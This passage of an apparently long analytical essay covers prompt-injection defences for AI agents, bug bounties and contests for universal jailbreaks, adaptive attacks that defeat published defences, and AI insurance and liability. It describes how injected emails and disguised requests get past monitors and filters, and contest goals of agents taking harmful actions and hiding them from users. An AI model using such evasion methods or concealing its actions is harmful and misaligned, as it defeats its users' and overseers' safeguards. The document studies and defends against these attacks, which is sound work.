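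| Added defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| Filter that limits the available tools | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
| FORGE with FIDES's policy | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% |
| FORGE with its own policy | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% |

FIDES's policy blocks every consequential call once the agent has read untrusted text, unless the recipient is allowed to receive the data. FORGE's policy checks whether the user asked for each action and where the action's target came from. It allowed nearly twice as many tasks with about the same security. The comparison may be unfair to FIDES because Palumbo and colleagues ran its policy in their own system. The result also provides little evidence about FIDES's planner, which is designed to avoid reading untrusted text.

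The filter in the second row has no guarantee. A language model reads the user's request and picks the tools that seem necessary, and an attacker can still misuse any of those. But the filter stopped most of the attacks and lowered the task completion rate by about ten points, half the drop under FORGE's own policy. A company with moderate losses at stake could reasonably prefer it, for the same reason that the company in the worked example bought the patch.

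Enforcement doesn't always reduce usefulness. Palumbo and colleagues also translated the written rules of a simulated airline and a simulated shop into Datalog and tested three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. With enforcement, the average success rate rose from 74.7% to 81.5% for the airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for the shop. When FORGE blocked an action, it returned the reason, and the agent could often correct its mistake. Guaranteed compliance helped because following the rules was part of the task in these tests. But someone first had to translate hundreds of lines of English into logic, which AWS's customers also found tedious.

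### Fewer interruptions

Kolluri and colleagues argue that comparing agents by completed tasks is unfair to designs with security guarantees. They reason that an unprotected agent acts freely in such a test, whereas in real use it would ask a person before doing anything consequential. They therefore count the approvals an agent needs for the tasks it completes. With labels, a person has to approve only the actions the software can't show to be safe. On AgentDojo, even a basic use of labels reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 with no loss of completed tasks. Prudentia, their version of FIDES in which the planner knows the policies, reduced them by a factor of up to 1.9.

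Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of data. If an email lists ten tasks, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten actions. But an injection that the user overlooks in the email could then affect all ten.

The best commercial argument for exact properties is probably that they could reduce how often staff have to approve an agent's actions. A company that has never been attacked may see little reason to pay for security, but it does notice these interruptions. Most of the agents in the survey by Pan and colleagues stopped for human intervention within ten steps. If a definition let them continue safely, the staff time saved could cover its cost even without an attack.

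### Attackers who know the defence

Narisetty and colleagues at the company LaunchSafe warn that researchers have mostly tested these designs against attacks chosen before the defence existed. Many defences inside the model did well on such tests but failed when Nasr and colleagues attacked them using knowledge of how they worked. To see whether defences outside the model would fail in the same way, Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, which checks an agent's calls against written rules.

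Narisetty and colleagues ran AgentDojo three times with a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B. Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack written specifically to get past Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time, less often than the ordinary attacks, so it may have been weak. They used only one template for it and did not try automated methods that optimize an attack using the model's internals. They describe their result as one small data point consistent with Progent's approach being harder to beat.

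An attack like this can reveal where a theorem doesn't apply without refuting it. Progent's weak point could be a careless rule, since a language model writes the rules. The attacks that still worked under FORGE involved the agent's final answer to the user, which the monitor didn't check.

Static tests can also hide the value of a guarantee. Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo for systems with several agents and ran 949 attacks on each model. None succeeded against GPT-5.5, even without CaMeL. A customer who compared products by this score would see no reason to accept fewer completed tasks in exchange for CaMeL's guarantee. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that this result may only reflect the attacks in the benchmark, since stronger adaptive attacks have succeeded against every frontier model tested.

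### What vendors use

Some of this work comes from vendors. Costa and colleagues at Microsoft write that critical uses in business, banking and medicine require deterministic guarantees. Narisetty and colleagues warn that a deployed form of FIDES treats data as trusted if someone forgets to label it.

The common safeguard in products is still to ask the user for confirmation before consequential actions. Kolluri and colleagues name OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's computer-use agent and GitHub Copilot as examples. Copilot's chat agent in the code editor Visual Studio Code can look things up on its own but needs approval for its other tool calls. Kolluri and colleagues consider the rules for when to ask to be imperfect, since agents may interrupt the user unnecessarily or fail to ask when they should.

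Dongol's examples show that exactly what the user approves also matters. In one, Alice approves a reply, and the monitor then permits the next email whatever it says, so an injected email can go out first and use up the approval. If the approval covers only the exact text of the reply, nothing else can go out. An attacker who can time the messages may still learn whether a secret matches the approved text, but this is a much smaller leak. A vendor could make this change without adopting FIDES or CaMeL, and a contract could require that the agent send only messages whose exact text the user has approved.

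Amazon and Google already use exact policies for ordinary access control. Palumbo and colleagues cite Amazon's Cedar, which evaluates policies with a formally verified method, and Google's Zanzibar, which grants access according to relationships between people and resources. These systems base decisions mainly on who is asking and what they are asking for. An agent's policy must also account for what influenced the request.

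Customers can add these controls without waiting for a vendor to build them in. Palumbo and colleagues attached FORGE to Copilot's chat agent and had it block the agent from uploading code until security scans had covered every recent edit. Progent can also work with an existing agent without changes to its internals. Narisetty and colleagues conclude that the problem of adding such controls to existing agents is solved, at least in prototype. If companies still don't adopt them, the more likely reasons are the tasks agents can no longer complete, the work of writing policies, and a lack of demand.

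### The same guarantee for a badly aligned model

All of these definitions describe interface properties, and FORGE enforces its policies without assuming anything about the model. If its policy forbids sending secret files to outsiders, even a model strongly disposed to send them can't do so through any channel the monitor covers.

The other designs need more care here because they trust the planner. FIDES lets an agent send data to anyone if no untrusted text influenced the decision, so a planner with bad aims could send out confidential files before reading anything untrusted. Dongol likewise assumes that the plan is sound, and CaMeL relies on the model to write a good plan. Even FORGE's rule against leaks to outsiders applies only when untrusted input was involved. A customer who distrusts the model itself needs a policy without that condition. Palumbo and colleagues also tested one such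 policy, under which an agent may never write to anyone with a lower security clearance than its own.

This work is arguably progress toward defining alignment. Staying within authorized scope is part of what people mean by alignment, and it now has an exact definition and a way to enforce it for any scope that a policy can express. Relative security also suggests a method. Dongol compares an agent with a copy that lacks one particular fault, rather than defining the failure event that Villa and colleagues left undefined. A similar comparison might work for other faults.

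The main argument against defining alignment this way is that the comparison works for security because a version of the agent without the fault is easy to describe. An agent that never obeys untrusted content is one that carries out its plan, which already contains the user's intention. To define honesty in the same way, we would need a copy of the model that is identical except that it never deceives, and describing that copy would require the definition of honesty we were looking for. The guarantees also hold equally for a model that tries to steal data at every opportunity and one that never does, so a customer can't use them to tell which it has bought.

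The second argument seems stronger the more customers depend on information from a model. In the job-applicant example, an injection or the quarantined model's own faults could produce a summary that describes the weakest candidate as the best. CaMeL would deliver that summary to Julie as planned, without violating control-flow integrity. A better monitor wouldn't help her, because the summary is supposed to reach her and only its content is wrong.

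## Attack contests and bug bounties: paying for breaks and patching them

The designs in the previous section come with proofs, but vendors mostly find out how well their safeguards work by paying outsiders to break them. In a bug bounty, a company offers a reward for a particular kind of break. In a contest, many people compete for prizes by attacking the same systems for a few weeks. The sponsor of either one has to say what counts as a break before paying for it, so it has to write at least part of a definition.

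### Who pays and what they buy

Anthropic and OpenAI mainly pay for universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that get a model to answer a whole set of forbidden questions. Anthropic's programme tests its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that screen conversations for dangerous content such as instructions for making chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a bounty of up to $15,000 on a prototype. Over two months, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours attacking it, and none found a jailbreak that got it to answer all ten questions. The prototype also refused too many harmless requests to be practical. In February 2025 Anthropic gave the public a week to try to make a guarded model answer eight questions. Nobody got it to answer them all in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, and Anthropic paid out $55,000.

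OpenAI has run similar bounties since July 2025, when its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) invited researchers to attack ChatGPT's agent. The next round, OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025), offered $25,000 for one prompt that got the model to answer all ten questions on biology and chemistry, and $10,000 for doing so with several prompts. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) made the bounty an ongoing private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000.

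Most of the big public contests are about agents. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on one that the security company Gray Swan ran in March and April 2025 with the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also sponsored it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) describes Gray Swan's follow-up, which covered only prompt injection. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay et al., 2025) reports the results of another contest, which Microsoft researchers helped organize. Participants emailed a simulated assistant and tried to make it send a message its user hadn't requested.

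| Programme | Participants | Attempts | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public demonstration | 339 | over 300,000 chats | 4 people answered all eight questions |
| LLMail-Inject, two rounds | 839 | 461,640 | under 1% in the first round |
| Gray Swan and AISI contest | almost 2,000 | about 1.8 million | over 62,000 |
| Gray Swan follow-up | 464 | about 272,000 | 8,648 |

The Gray Swan and AISI contest had a prize fund of $171,800, so its sponsors paid about $2.80 for each successful attack. A universal jailbreak costs them thousands of times as much, because it is much rarer and has to work on every question.

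The findings mostly go to the developers. Anthropic and OpenAI both require bounty participants to sign non-disclosure agreements, and Anthropic's covers even jailbreaks it has already fixed. After the follow-up contest, Dziemian and colleagues gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones. They gave the full set to the British and American government institutes and published 95 attacks on one open-weight model. Abdelnabi and colleagues, by contrast, published every submission to their contest.

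Customers don't appear among the sponsors. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* ties one bounty round to the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards required to deploy more capable models. Anthropic's wish to sell such models therefore creates demand for this kind of test, but the requirement comes from its own policy, not a buyer's contract.

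### Why old attacks are a poor test

Researchers often test a new defence on already published attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) instead assumed an attacker who knows the defence and has plenty of computing power. The team, which included people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested twelve published defences of four kinds: added instructions in the prompt, extra training, filters, and checks that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. For each defence, they chose an automated method that proposes attacks, scores the results and revises the most promising attempts.

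Most of the twelve defences originally had reported attack success rates near zero. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. One defence, which Palumbo and colleagues also used as their baseline, repeats the user's request after any untrusted text. It let through as few as 1% of a standard set of attacks, but more than 95% of the adaptive ones. The attack success rate against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, rose from 2% to 96%. The most effective filter still failed 71% of the time.

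Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 people attacked defended agents in 40 challenges. The participants beat every challenge. On a subset of defences and tasks that both the participants and the automated search attacked, the search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the participants, taken together, succeeded in all of them.

A fixed test measures the wrong quantity. Let p(a) be the probability that attack a works against a given system. A test with n published attacks estimates their average:

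(p(a₁) + p(a₂) + … + p(aₙ)) / n

An attacker needs only one attack with a high p(a), and it doesn't have to be on the list. A developer who trains a filter to recognize all n listed attacks can bring their average p(a) close to zero without weakening the best unlisted attack.

Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed the emails from LLMail-Inject, unchanged, against models that had not been in the contest. The emails succeeded 32% of the time against Meta SecAlign, compared with below 5% for attacks in existing benchmarks. They succeeded about 23% of the time against GPT-5, compared with at most 0.2% for attacks in several tests for agents.

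Contest scores are more informative because participants adapt, but they are easy to misread. In the follow-up contest, 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, the lowest rate of the 13 models. That rate gives an attacker a better than even chance of success after 139 attempts only if every attempt has the same, independent chance. The model's weaknesses were evidently concentrated in certain tasks, because 24 of the 37 scenarios were never broken, compared with about seven expected if equally effective attempts had been spread evenly over them. A customer's risk therefore depends heavily on which tasks it gives the model.

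Nasr and colleagues did not try to measure the resources needed to break a defence. Some of their automated attacks had access to a filter's confidence score, which a real attacker might not have. None of the twelve defences fixes the agent's plan in advance, as CaMeL does, so the study is not evidence against such designs.

### The prize rule as a definition

The prize rule for LLMail-Inject and the one from OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) can be compared with the four parts of a precise definition.

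| Part | LLMail-Inject | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty |
|---|---|---|
| System | A named model, a named defence and a fixed task | GPT-5.5 with its moderation |
| Attacker's powers | Write one email, knowing how the defence works but not seeing the assistant's output | Write one prompt in a new chat |
| Failure | The defence misses the email, and the assistant sends the word "confirmation" to a set address | The model answers all five safety questions without triggering moderation |
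| Measure | Whether an attack succeeds | Whether an attack succeeds |

LLMail-Inject's basic rule is about as exact as the forgery game. Software can check whether the message was sent, so nobody has to interpret the result. A designer could prove that an assistant meets the rule, for example by removing its ability to send email while it summarizes an inbox. But the rule covers only a very narrow interface property, so an assistant that never sends "confirmation" to that address might still send a password somewhere else.

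OpenAI's rule looks similar but depends on what counts as an answer. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the research paper behind Anthropic's system, includes the instructions for a language model that grades answers. The grader checks whether an answer covers a minimum number of topics, but also assesses whether an incomplete answer makes "significant progress". *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter count in later rounds. A response is harmful if it satisfies at least half as many points on a marking scheme as an unguarded model's response does. A jailbreak is a "high-risk vulnerability" if it gets harmful responses to more than five of the eight questions. These thresholds are exact, but language models write the marking schemes and mark the responses.

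The term "universal" was also hard to apply. Four people got detailed answers to all eight questions in the public demonstration, and Anthropic decided that one of them had a universal jailbreak. It called a second one borderline, because the participant had fed the model parts of one answer and had substantially changed the prompt for some questions. It decided that the other two didn't meet its guidelines, but paid them anyway. The guidelines evidently didn't settle how much a prompt may change before it becomes a different jailbreak. Anthropic's current rules leave such matters to its "sole criteria and discretion".

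Even an unambiguous contest rule would cover only the questions on the list. Sponsors have good reason to keep dangerous questions secret, but then customers can't judge how well the questions represent the harms they care about. Someone who wants help with one weapon also needs only one answer, so a jailbreak that fails the contest could still work for them.

The larger gap is that a prize rule defines when a system has failed but gives no way to show that it never will. Nasr and colleagues write that the most an evaluation can do is "fail to prove that the defense is broken". Cryptographers close this gap with a proof, but nobody knows how to write one for a rule that depends on a language model's judgement of an answer.

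The follow-up contest had both kinds of rule. To win, a participant usually had to make the agent take a harmful action and hide it from the user in its final message. Software checked the action by matching the agent's tool calls against a pattern. A language model scored the message from 0 to 10, and the attack passed if every score was above 7. Dziemian and colleagues took that threshold from earlier contests and did not tune it on their own data. Telling the user what it has done is part of an agent's honesty, so this contest is one of the few cases where anyone has had to turn an alignment property into a rule for paying money.

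### Whether breaking gets harder

Repeated rounds seem to have made attacks harder, at least for the harms that developers worry about most. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that its testers found universal jailbreaks in every system they tried, but that finding one for biological misuse took about 40 times as long with one model as with another released six months earlier. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by an AISI researcher (Davies, 2025), gives the times as 10 minutes for the earlier model and 7 hours for the later one.

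The improvement is narrow. In one comparison from the talk, a jailbreak for biological misuse took five hours and one for other harmful content took ten minutes. Davies attributes this to developers deliberately investing in a subset of requests. The bounties pay for jailbreaks in the same subset, but developers may have chosen both for the same reason, so the overlap doesn't show that the bounties caused the improvement.

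Cunningham and colleagues provide the most detailed record of successive rounds. In 695,000 attempts on their previous generation of classifiers, participants found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities. Four of these were universal, and finding one took 27 hours on average. The researchers then had the classifier read each answer together with the question, and later added a low-compute check of the model's internal signals to decide which conversations need closer inspection. In about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts on the final system, participants found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak.

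At the earlier rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced between three and four high-risk vulnerabilities, so finding only one could be partly luck. The questions and rewards also changed between some rounds. A bounty's result also depends on who enters: participants found no universal jailbreak in an intermediate version, but experts outside the programme found some with substantial effort and automated tools.

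LLMail-Inject's organizers also patched their defences after the first round. They improved the filters, blocked old attacks and close paraphrases of them, and added defensive instructions. In the second round, nobody beat GPT-4o-mini when all the defences ran together. Abdelnabi and colleagues caution that they changed too many things at once to say which changes helped. The second round also had about a quarter as many submissions as the first.

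Developers have also raised their rewards, with Anthropic going from $15,000 to $35,000 and OpenAI from $25,000 to $50,000. The increases could mean that jailbreaks are harder to find or that the companies want them more. OpenAI's two rewards may not be comparable, because its challenge had shrunk from ten questions to five by the GPT-5.5 round.

### A limit on filters

More rounds may not produce a filter that needs no further patches. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), Shafi Goldwasser, whose work with Micali began provable security, and several co-authors study filters that are separate from the model and check either the prompt or the response. They show that both kinds of filtering face computational barriers, under standard cryptographic assumptions about which problems are too hard to compute. Roughly, someone can disguise a harmful request so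 that a powerful model can recover it but a filter with less computing power can't tell it from an innocent one.

The result rules out a general guarantee, but a particular product's filter could still stop nearly everything that people actually try. The result concerns filters with only black-box access, meaning they can use the model's inputs and outputs but not its internals. Anthropic's latest system uses the model's internal signals, so the result may not apply to it directly.

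Jailbreaks that disguise the text also give attackers worse answers, because the model has to work through the disguise. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions under two such jailbreaks. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. A more capable model might lose less accuracy.

No contest could have established this limit, because the proof covers filters that nobody has built. The limit is useful to a buyer even without a definition of "harmful", because it means a vendor who offers a separate filter as a complete guarantee is probably promising too much.

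### Patches now or definitions later

Contests and bounties could delay precise definitions by making patches good enough. Cunningham and colleagues cut the computation their safeguards needed to 3.5% of the previous generation's, and the final system refused only 0.05% of real requests. If patches also last longer, the case for a guarantee weakens further, as in the earlier worked example. A developer can also publish how many hours attackers spent without success, which is easier for a customer to understand than a theorem.

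They could also be collecting material for later definitions, much as published attacks on TLS helped researchers analyse TLS 1.3. There are some signs of this with agents. The follow-up contest required attacks to stay hidden, which earlier agent benchmarks had not. Dziemian and colleagues also found one family of nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. They concluded that training models to resist attacks is not enough, and called for designs that keep untrusted text from controlling what an agent does.

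The exact definitions that exist for agents, such as relative security, did not come from contest data. The contests have done more to give people a reason to adopt designs that meet these definitions than to help anyone write the definitions.

The second reading seems more likely for prompt injection, where software can check many of the failures and at least one large set of attacks is public. The first seems more likely for jailbreaks. Outside researchers can't study most of the jailbreaks that Anthropic and OpenAI buy, because the people who found them have agreed not to describe them.

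## Insurance policies and liability rules: what they require of AI systems

When an AI agent causes a loss, the cost falls on the victim, the company that ran the agent, or an insurer. These parties therefore have more reason than most to care what counts as safe behaviour. In the experiment by Dulleck and colleagues, sellers behaved much better when they were liable for the outcome than when buyers could only verify what the sellers had supplied. An insurer also has to state in writing which failures it covers, so insurance policies are a good place to look for definitions.

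### Many customers, one model

To price a policy, an insurer estimates how often losses occur, how large they are, and how likely they are to occur together. There are few published losses from prompt injection, so the insurer has little data for estimating frequency. The size of a loss depends on how much authority the customer gives its agent. The likelihood of simultaneous losses may be the hardest to estimate, because many customers' agents run on the same few models and could share a flaw.

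Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance per year of losing $600,000. It expects ten claims costing $6 million, so a premium of $6,000 per company covers the average cost. The standard deviation of the number of claims is

√( n p (1 − p) (1 + (n − 1)ρ) )

where n is the number of companies, p is each one's chance of a loss, and ρ is the correlation between any two companies' losses. If the losses are independent, ρ is 0 and the standard deviation is about 3 claims. The insurer would then see more than 20 claims in less than one year out of 500. If ρ is only 0.1, the standard deviation rises to about 32 claims, or $19 million. If all the companies fail together or not at all, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $600 million in the other. The average cost is the same in every case, but the insurer needs far more capital to survive the bad year.

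Chubb's *Insurance Purchasing in the Age of AI* warns that an AI system can also repeat one mistake across many decisions within a single company before anyone notices.

A proven limit on what agents can do would help with all of this. If a monitor stops an agent from paying out more than $10,000 a day, the insurer knows the largest daily loss from payments, and a new prompt injection can't raise it for any customer. But a gap in the proof, like the one in the Bluetooth proof, would expose every customer that used the design. The insurer can also limit its own losses more simply, by capping what the policy pays or refusing to cover AI, and neither requires knowing how the agent behaves.

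### Exclusions that define AI

The broker Aon estimates that policies that don't mention AI cover more than 90% of insured AI risks, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times. This is known as "silent" cover. If an AI transcription tool malfunctions and a patient gets the wrong dose, the National Law Review considers the injury an ordinary healthcare claim that should stay covered unless the policy excludes it.

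Insurers are now adding AI exclusions to their policies. Verisk's ISO unit, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, made three available in January 2026. They apply to general liability insurance, which covers a business against claims by outsiders. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) gives Verisk's descriptions of them.

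| Form | What the insurer won't cover if it arises out of generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes defamation) |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under the part of a policy that covers products and completed work |

Insurers can choose whether to use these forms. Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don’t Know They’ve Lost Cover*, reports that 2,369 records of generative-AI exclusions were in force across 49 states by mid-2026. Erin Kenneally, whom he interviewed, cautions that an insurer may file an exclusion without applying it. The insurer WR Berkley has written an "absolute" exclusion for claims arising from "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence" by anyone.

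Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), the one-page text of CG 40 48, defines generative AI as a machine-based system that learns from data and can create content or responses. This definition does not distinguish safe systems from unsafe ones. A company whose agent can provably write only to listed addresses loses the same cover as one whose agent can write to anybody. The exclusion therefore gives companies no reason to adopt the safer design.

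Insurers have a reason to define AI precisely, because courts interpret ambiguous wording against the insurer that wrote it. Their early attempts were poor. Gale (2025) found that Frederick Mutual had defined AI as "anything that uses artificial intelligence", and that Philadelphia Insurance, in a filing it later withdrew, had defined generative AI as the content rather than the tool that makes it. Berkley adapted an OECD definition so broad that it might cover an ordinary statistical model.

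The definition of a single event can matter just as much. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 wrong payments of $5,000 each, and the customer must bear the first $10,000 of each event. If every payment is a separate event, the insurer pays nothing. If they are all one event, it pays $4,990,000, or up to the policy's limit. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), an article by the British law firm Stewarts, warns that this choice could make cover "either very valuable or worthless". According to Insurance Business' *Chaucer, Armilla bet big on standalone AI coverage*, the insurers Chaucer and Armilla addressed a related problem by setting rules in advance for dividing a loss between the cyber and AI policies in their combined product. The insurance market can evidently produce exact terms, but these terms determine who pays for a loss rather than what counts as alignment.

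Brokers are resisting the exclusions. In October 2026 Nick Studer, who heads Marsh's brokerage arm, wrote to leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and that Marsh would advise clients to seek cover elsewhere if their insurer did so. He accepted that autonomous agents create new kinds of exposure, which brokers, insurers and clients would have to work out together. Marsh negotiates for companies that buy insurance, so the letter is some evidence that they want to keep their cover. As the Hindustan Times describes the letter, Studer did not ask for a standard of safe behaviour.

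### Insuring an error rate

Some insurers sell cover specifically for AI, and they have to measure something before they can price it. Munich Re, which has sold such cover since 2018, pays for unexpected errors in a model's everyday performance and builds each policy around the performance measures that matter most to the customer. According to slides from the Casualty Actuarial Society (2023), the insurer treats a model's predictions as a portfolio with a statistical error rate and covers errors above the expected number.

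In a simple version, the insurer tests the model and agrees a normal error rate t with the customer. If the model then makes E errors in N predictions, and each costs c dollars, the insurer pays

c × max(0, E − tN)

*AI Insurance Emerges as Chatbot Failures Highlight New Liabilities* gives the example of an insured chatbot whose accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. In 10,000 conversations, the policyholder would expect 500 errors and get 1,500. The policy would cover the extra 1,000 but not the expected 500, even if one of those were a disaster.

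Air Canada had to honour a discount that its chatbot invented. Armilla said its chatbot policy would have applied if the chatbot had performed well below expectations, according to The Decoder's *Lloyd's insurers launch first AI chatbot error policies*. One false promise by a chatbot that otherwise performed as expected might not have qualified.

A policy like this comes close to a precise definition because it specifies the system, the errors that count and how they are measured. But the agreed error rate is reliable only in conditions like those of the test. The slides describe two ways conditions can change. In covariate shift, the model gets different kinds of input. In concept drift, the right answer for the same input changes, as when a house's value falls with the market. Notes to the podcast Data Science Conversations mention house-valuation systems that lost more than $300 million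 when prices dropped. The insurer can charge for this uncertainty, but prompt injection is harder to price because an attacker chooses the inputs that work best.

Munich Re's guarantees also concern tasks where someone eventually learns the right answer. The same podcast notes mention guarantees of 99.9% for preventing card fraud and 100% for detecting faults in solar panels. Cardholders report fraud, and engineers can inspect a panel. An insurer would find it much harder to count a model's dishonest answers. A product Chaucer developed with Armilla covers false outputs, declining performance and "deviations from expected AI behaviour". The insurer and the policyholder would have to agree on what behaviour they expected before they could apply that last phrase to honesty.

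The policies are small compared with the largest risks. Specialist insurers think the biggest AI companies' potential liabilities run into tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. Munich Re covers up to $50 million, and Armilla offers $25 million or more. *Mosaic and Munich Re introduce AI-specific insurance for developers* (Mixides, 2026) describes a policy for AI vendors that covers "defined AI performance failures" up to $15 million. But $50 million would easily cover the loss of the hypothetical company that might lose $600,000 when its agent fails. Such a company could reasonably buy a patch and an insurance policy without ever asking for a proof.

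### What AIUC-1 requires

Insurers often use simulations to estimate how frequently an AI system fails. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup co-founded by former Anthropic employee Rune Kvist, has built a certification scheme for AI agents based on such tests. Kvist told Fortune (2025) that agents that pass could get better insurance terms, as cars with airbags do. AIUC's scheme is probably the clearest attempt to make premiums depend on safe design.

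The Cloud Security Alliance describes AIUC's certification process. AIUC first helps the vendor fix gaps in its policies and technical controls. It then tests the agent with simulated attacks, and an auditor examines the evidence. AIUC issues the certificate and repeats its tests every quarter. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, sent to the Financial Stability Board (FSB) in July 2026, reproduces the requirements of its standard, AIUC-1.

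| Requirement | What the vendor must do | What kind of requirement it is |
|---|---|---|
| D003 | Stop unauthorized tool calls, for instance with a list of approved tools and caps on transactions | An interface property, though the vendor sets the limits |
| D004 | Have outside experts test tool calls at least every three months | A test with no stated maximum failure rate |
| C003 | Adopt safeguards against harmful outputs, including deception | An alignment property, named but not defined |
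| E001 | Write a plan for responding to security breaches | A process standard |

AIUC-1 is therefore mostly a checklist, some of whose items are tests. AIUC separately lists the evidence it expects, and may apply a pass mark in practice. According to the notes for the podcast episode *AIUC-1*, whose guests came from AIUC and its first accredited auditor, a vendor either passes thousands of adversarial scans or doesn't. Even a perfect result would cover only the attacks in the scans, and work by Nasr and colleagues suggests that this is a poor guide to how an agent would withstand new ones.

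AIUC's advice to the FSB, which coordinates financial regulators, is more exact than these requirements. It recommends that banks document an "operating envelope" for each high-risk agent, meaning the tasks, users, data, tools, actions and limits the bank has approved. It also recommends that they record the test conditions and acceptable results. In AIUC's example, an agent may issue refunds only through approved tools and within set transaction limits. A bank that wrote down exact limits, the attacks it wanted to withstand and an acceptable failure rate would have a precise definition of alignment for that agent.

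However, AIUC leaves those decisions to the bank. It also advises banks to rely on records of what an agent did, because a model's account of its own reasoning may be wrong. That is sensible, but the evidence will then show what happened at the interface, not what the model was trying to do. AIUC acknowledges that such assurance "does not guarantee safety".

In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser points out that the vendor chooses which agent to certify and which auditor to hire, while AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance. He compares this to credit-rating agencies that took fees from the companies they rated. Anderson had a similar complaint about the Common Criteria. AIUC's founders reply that they lose money if a certified agent causes claims. This gives AIUC a reason to test well, provided it bears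 a substantial share of those claims, but it would need only a failure rate for that, not a precise definition of alignment.

### The cyber-insurance precedent

Cyber insurance has already moved from silent cover to exclusions and then to specialized policies, so it can help predict what AI insurers will require. *Does Insurance Have a Future in Governing Cybersecurity?* (2020), by Daniel Woods and Tyler Moore, examines how insurers influence security by assessing applicants, prescribing controls and helping after an incident, and identifies market conditions that limit this influence. An insurer that inspects customers more strictly than its competitors may lose them.

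The usual controls in cyber insurance are ones an underwriter can ask about on a form, such as two-factor authentication for staff, security updates, and monitoring of the company's machines. These are useful precautions, but they don't define what a secure system must achieve.

Standard cyber controls also seem poorly suited to AI. Kenneally examined 357 publicly reported AI incidents from roughly April 2025 to March 2026 and found that no standard control would have helped in 329 of them, or 92%. In the other 28, controls would have helped only partially. She classified the incidents herself, and her company aims to sell underwriters evidence about AI risk, so the exact figure deserves some caution. But her explanation is convincing. She told Hinton that the usual controls can confirm an employee's identity but can't establish whether an AI system's decision was accurate or within its authority.

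A list of permitted actions would address part of that gap, and an underwriter could easily add a question about it to the form. If insurers learn from AI claims as they did from cyber claims, they may spread designs such as FIDES and CaMeL after researchers develop them. The free-rider problem gives insurers less reason to pay for the research themselves.

### When a company would owe the secure design

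Courts may give companies a stronger reason to adopt an exact guarantee. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), the American judge Learned Hand proposed a formula for negligence. A company that fails to take a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L the size of that harm. Courts seldom calculate this with actual numbers, but it shows how the existence of a secure design can change what a company owes.

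This example uses the earlier hypothetical choice between a patch and a guaranteed design, with the same failure rates and costs (including lost work), and an assumed total cost of $900,000 per failure.

| Precaution | Extra cost per year | Failures avoided per year | Loss avoided per year | Owed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch instead of nothing | $10,000 | 0.08 | $72,000 | Yes |
| Guaranteed design instead of patch | $60,000 | 0.10 | $90,000 | Yes |
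| The same design, with an even chance that the guarantee is empty | $60,000 | 0.01 | $9,000 | No |

If nobody sells the guaranteed design, the company has taken enough care by buying the patch, even though it can still expect a failure about once every eight years. Once the design is on sale and the company can check the guarantee, the patch is no longer enough. In the third row, the same design is on sale but the company can't tell whether the guarantee is genuine, so the patch is still enough. A definition that made the guarantee checkable would therefore create a legal duty to buy the design.

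Liability would also make the guaranteed design cheaper for the company than the patch. The company chose the patch earlier because half of each loss fell on outsiders, whom it would now have to compensate.

A company couldn't necessarily defend itself by showing that its competitors also relied on patches. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand's court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm, partly because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time, but the court ruled that a whole industry could be too slow to adopt an available device. A lawyer could make the same argument about control-flow integrity. The defendant would reply that CaMeL completes fewer tasks than an unprotected agent and that nobody has tested it for long in real businesses.

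### How courts manage without a definition

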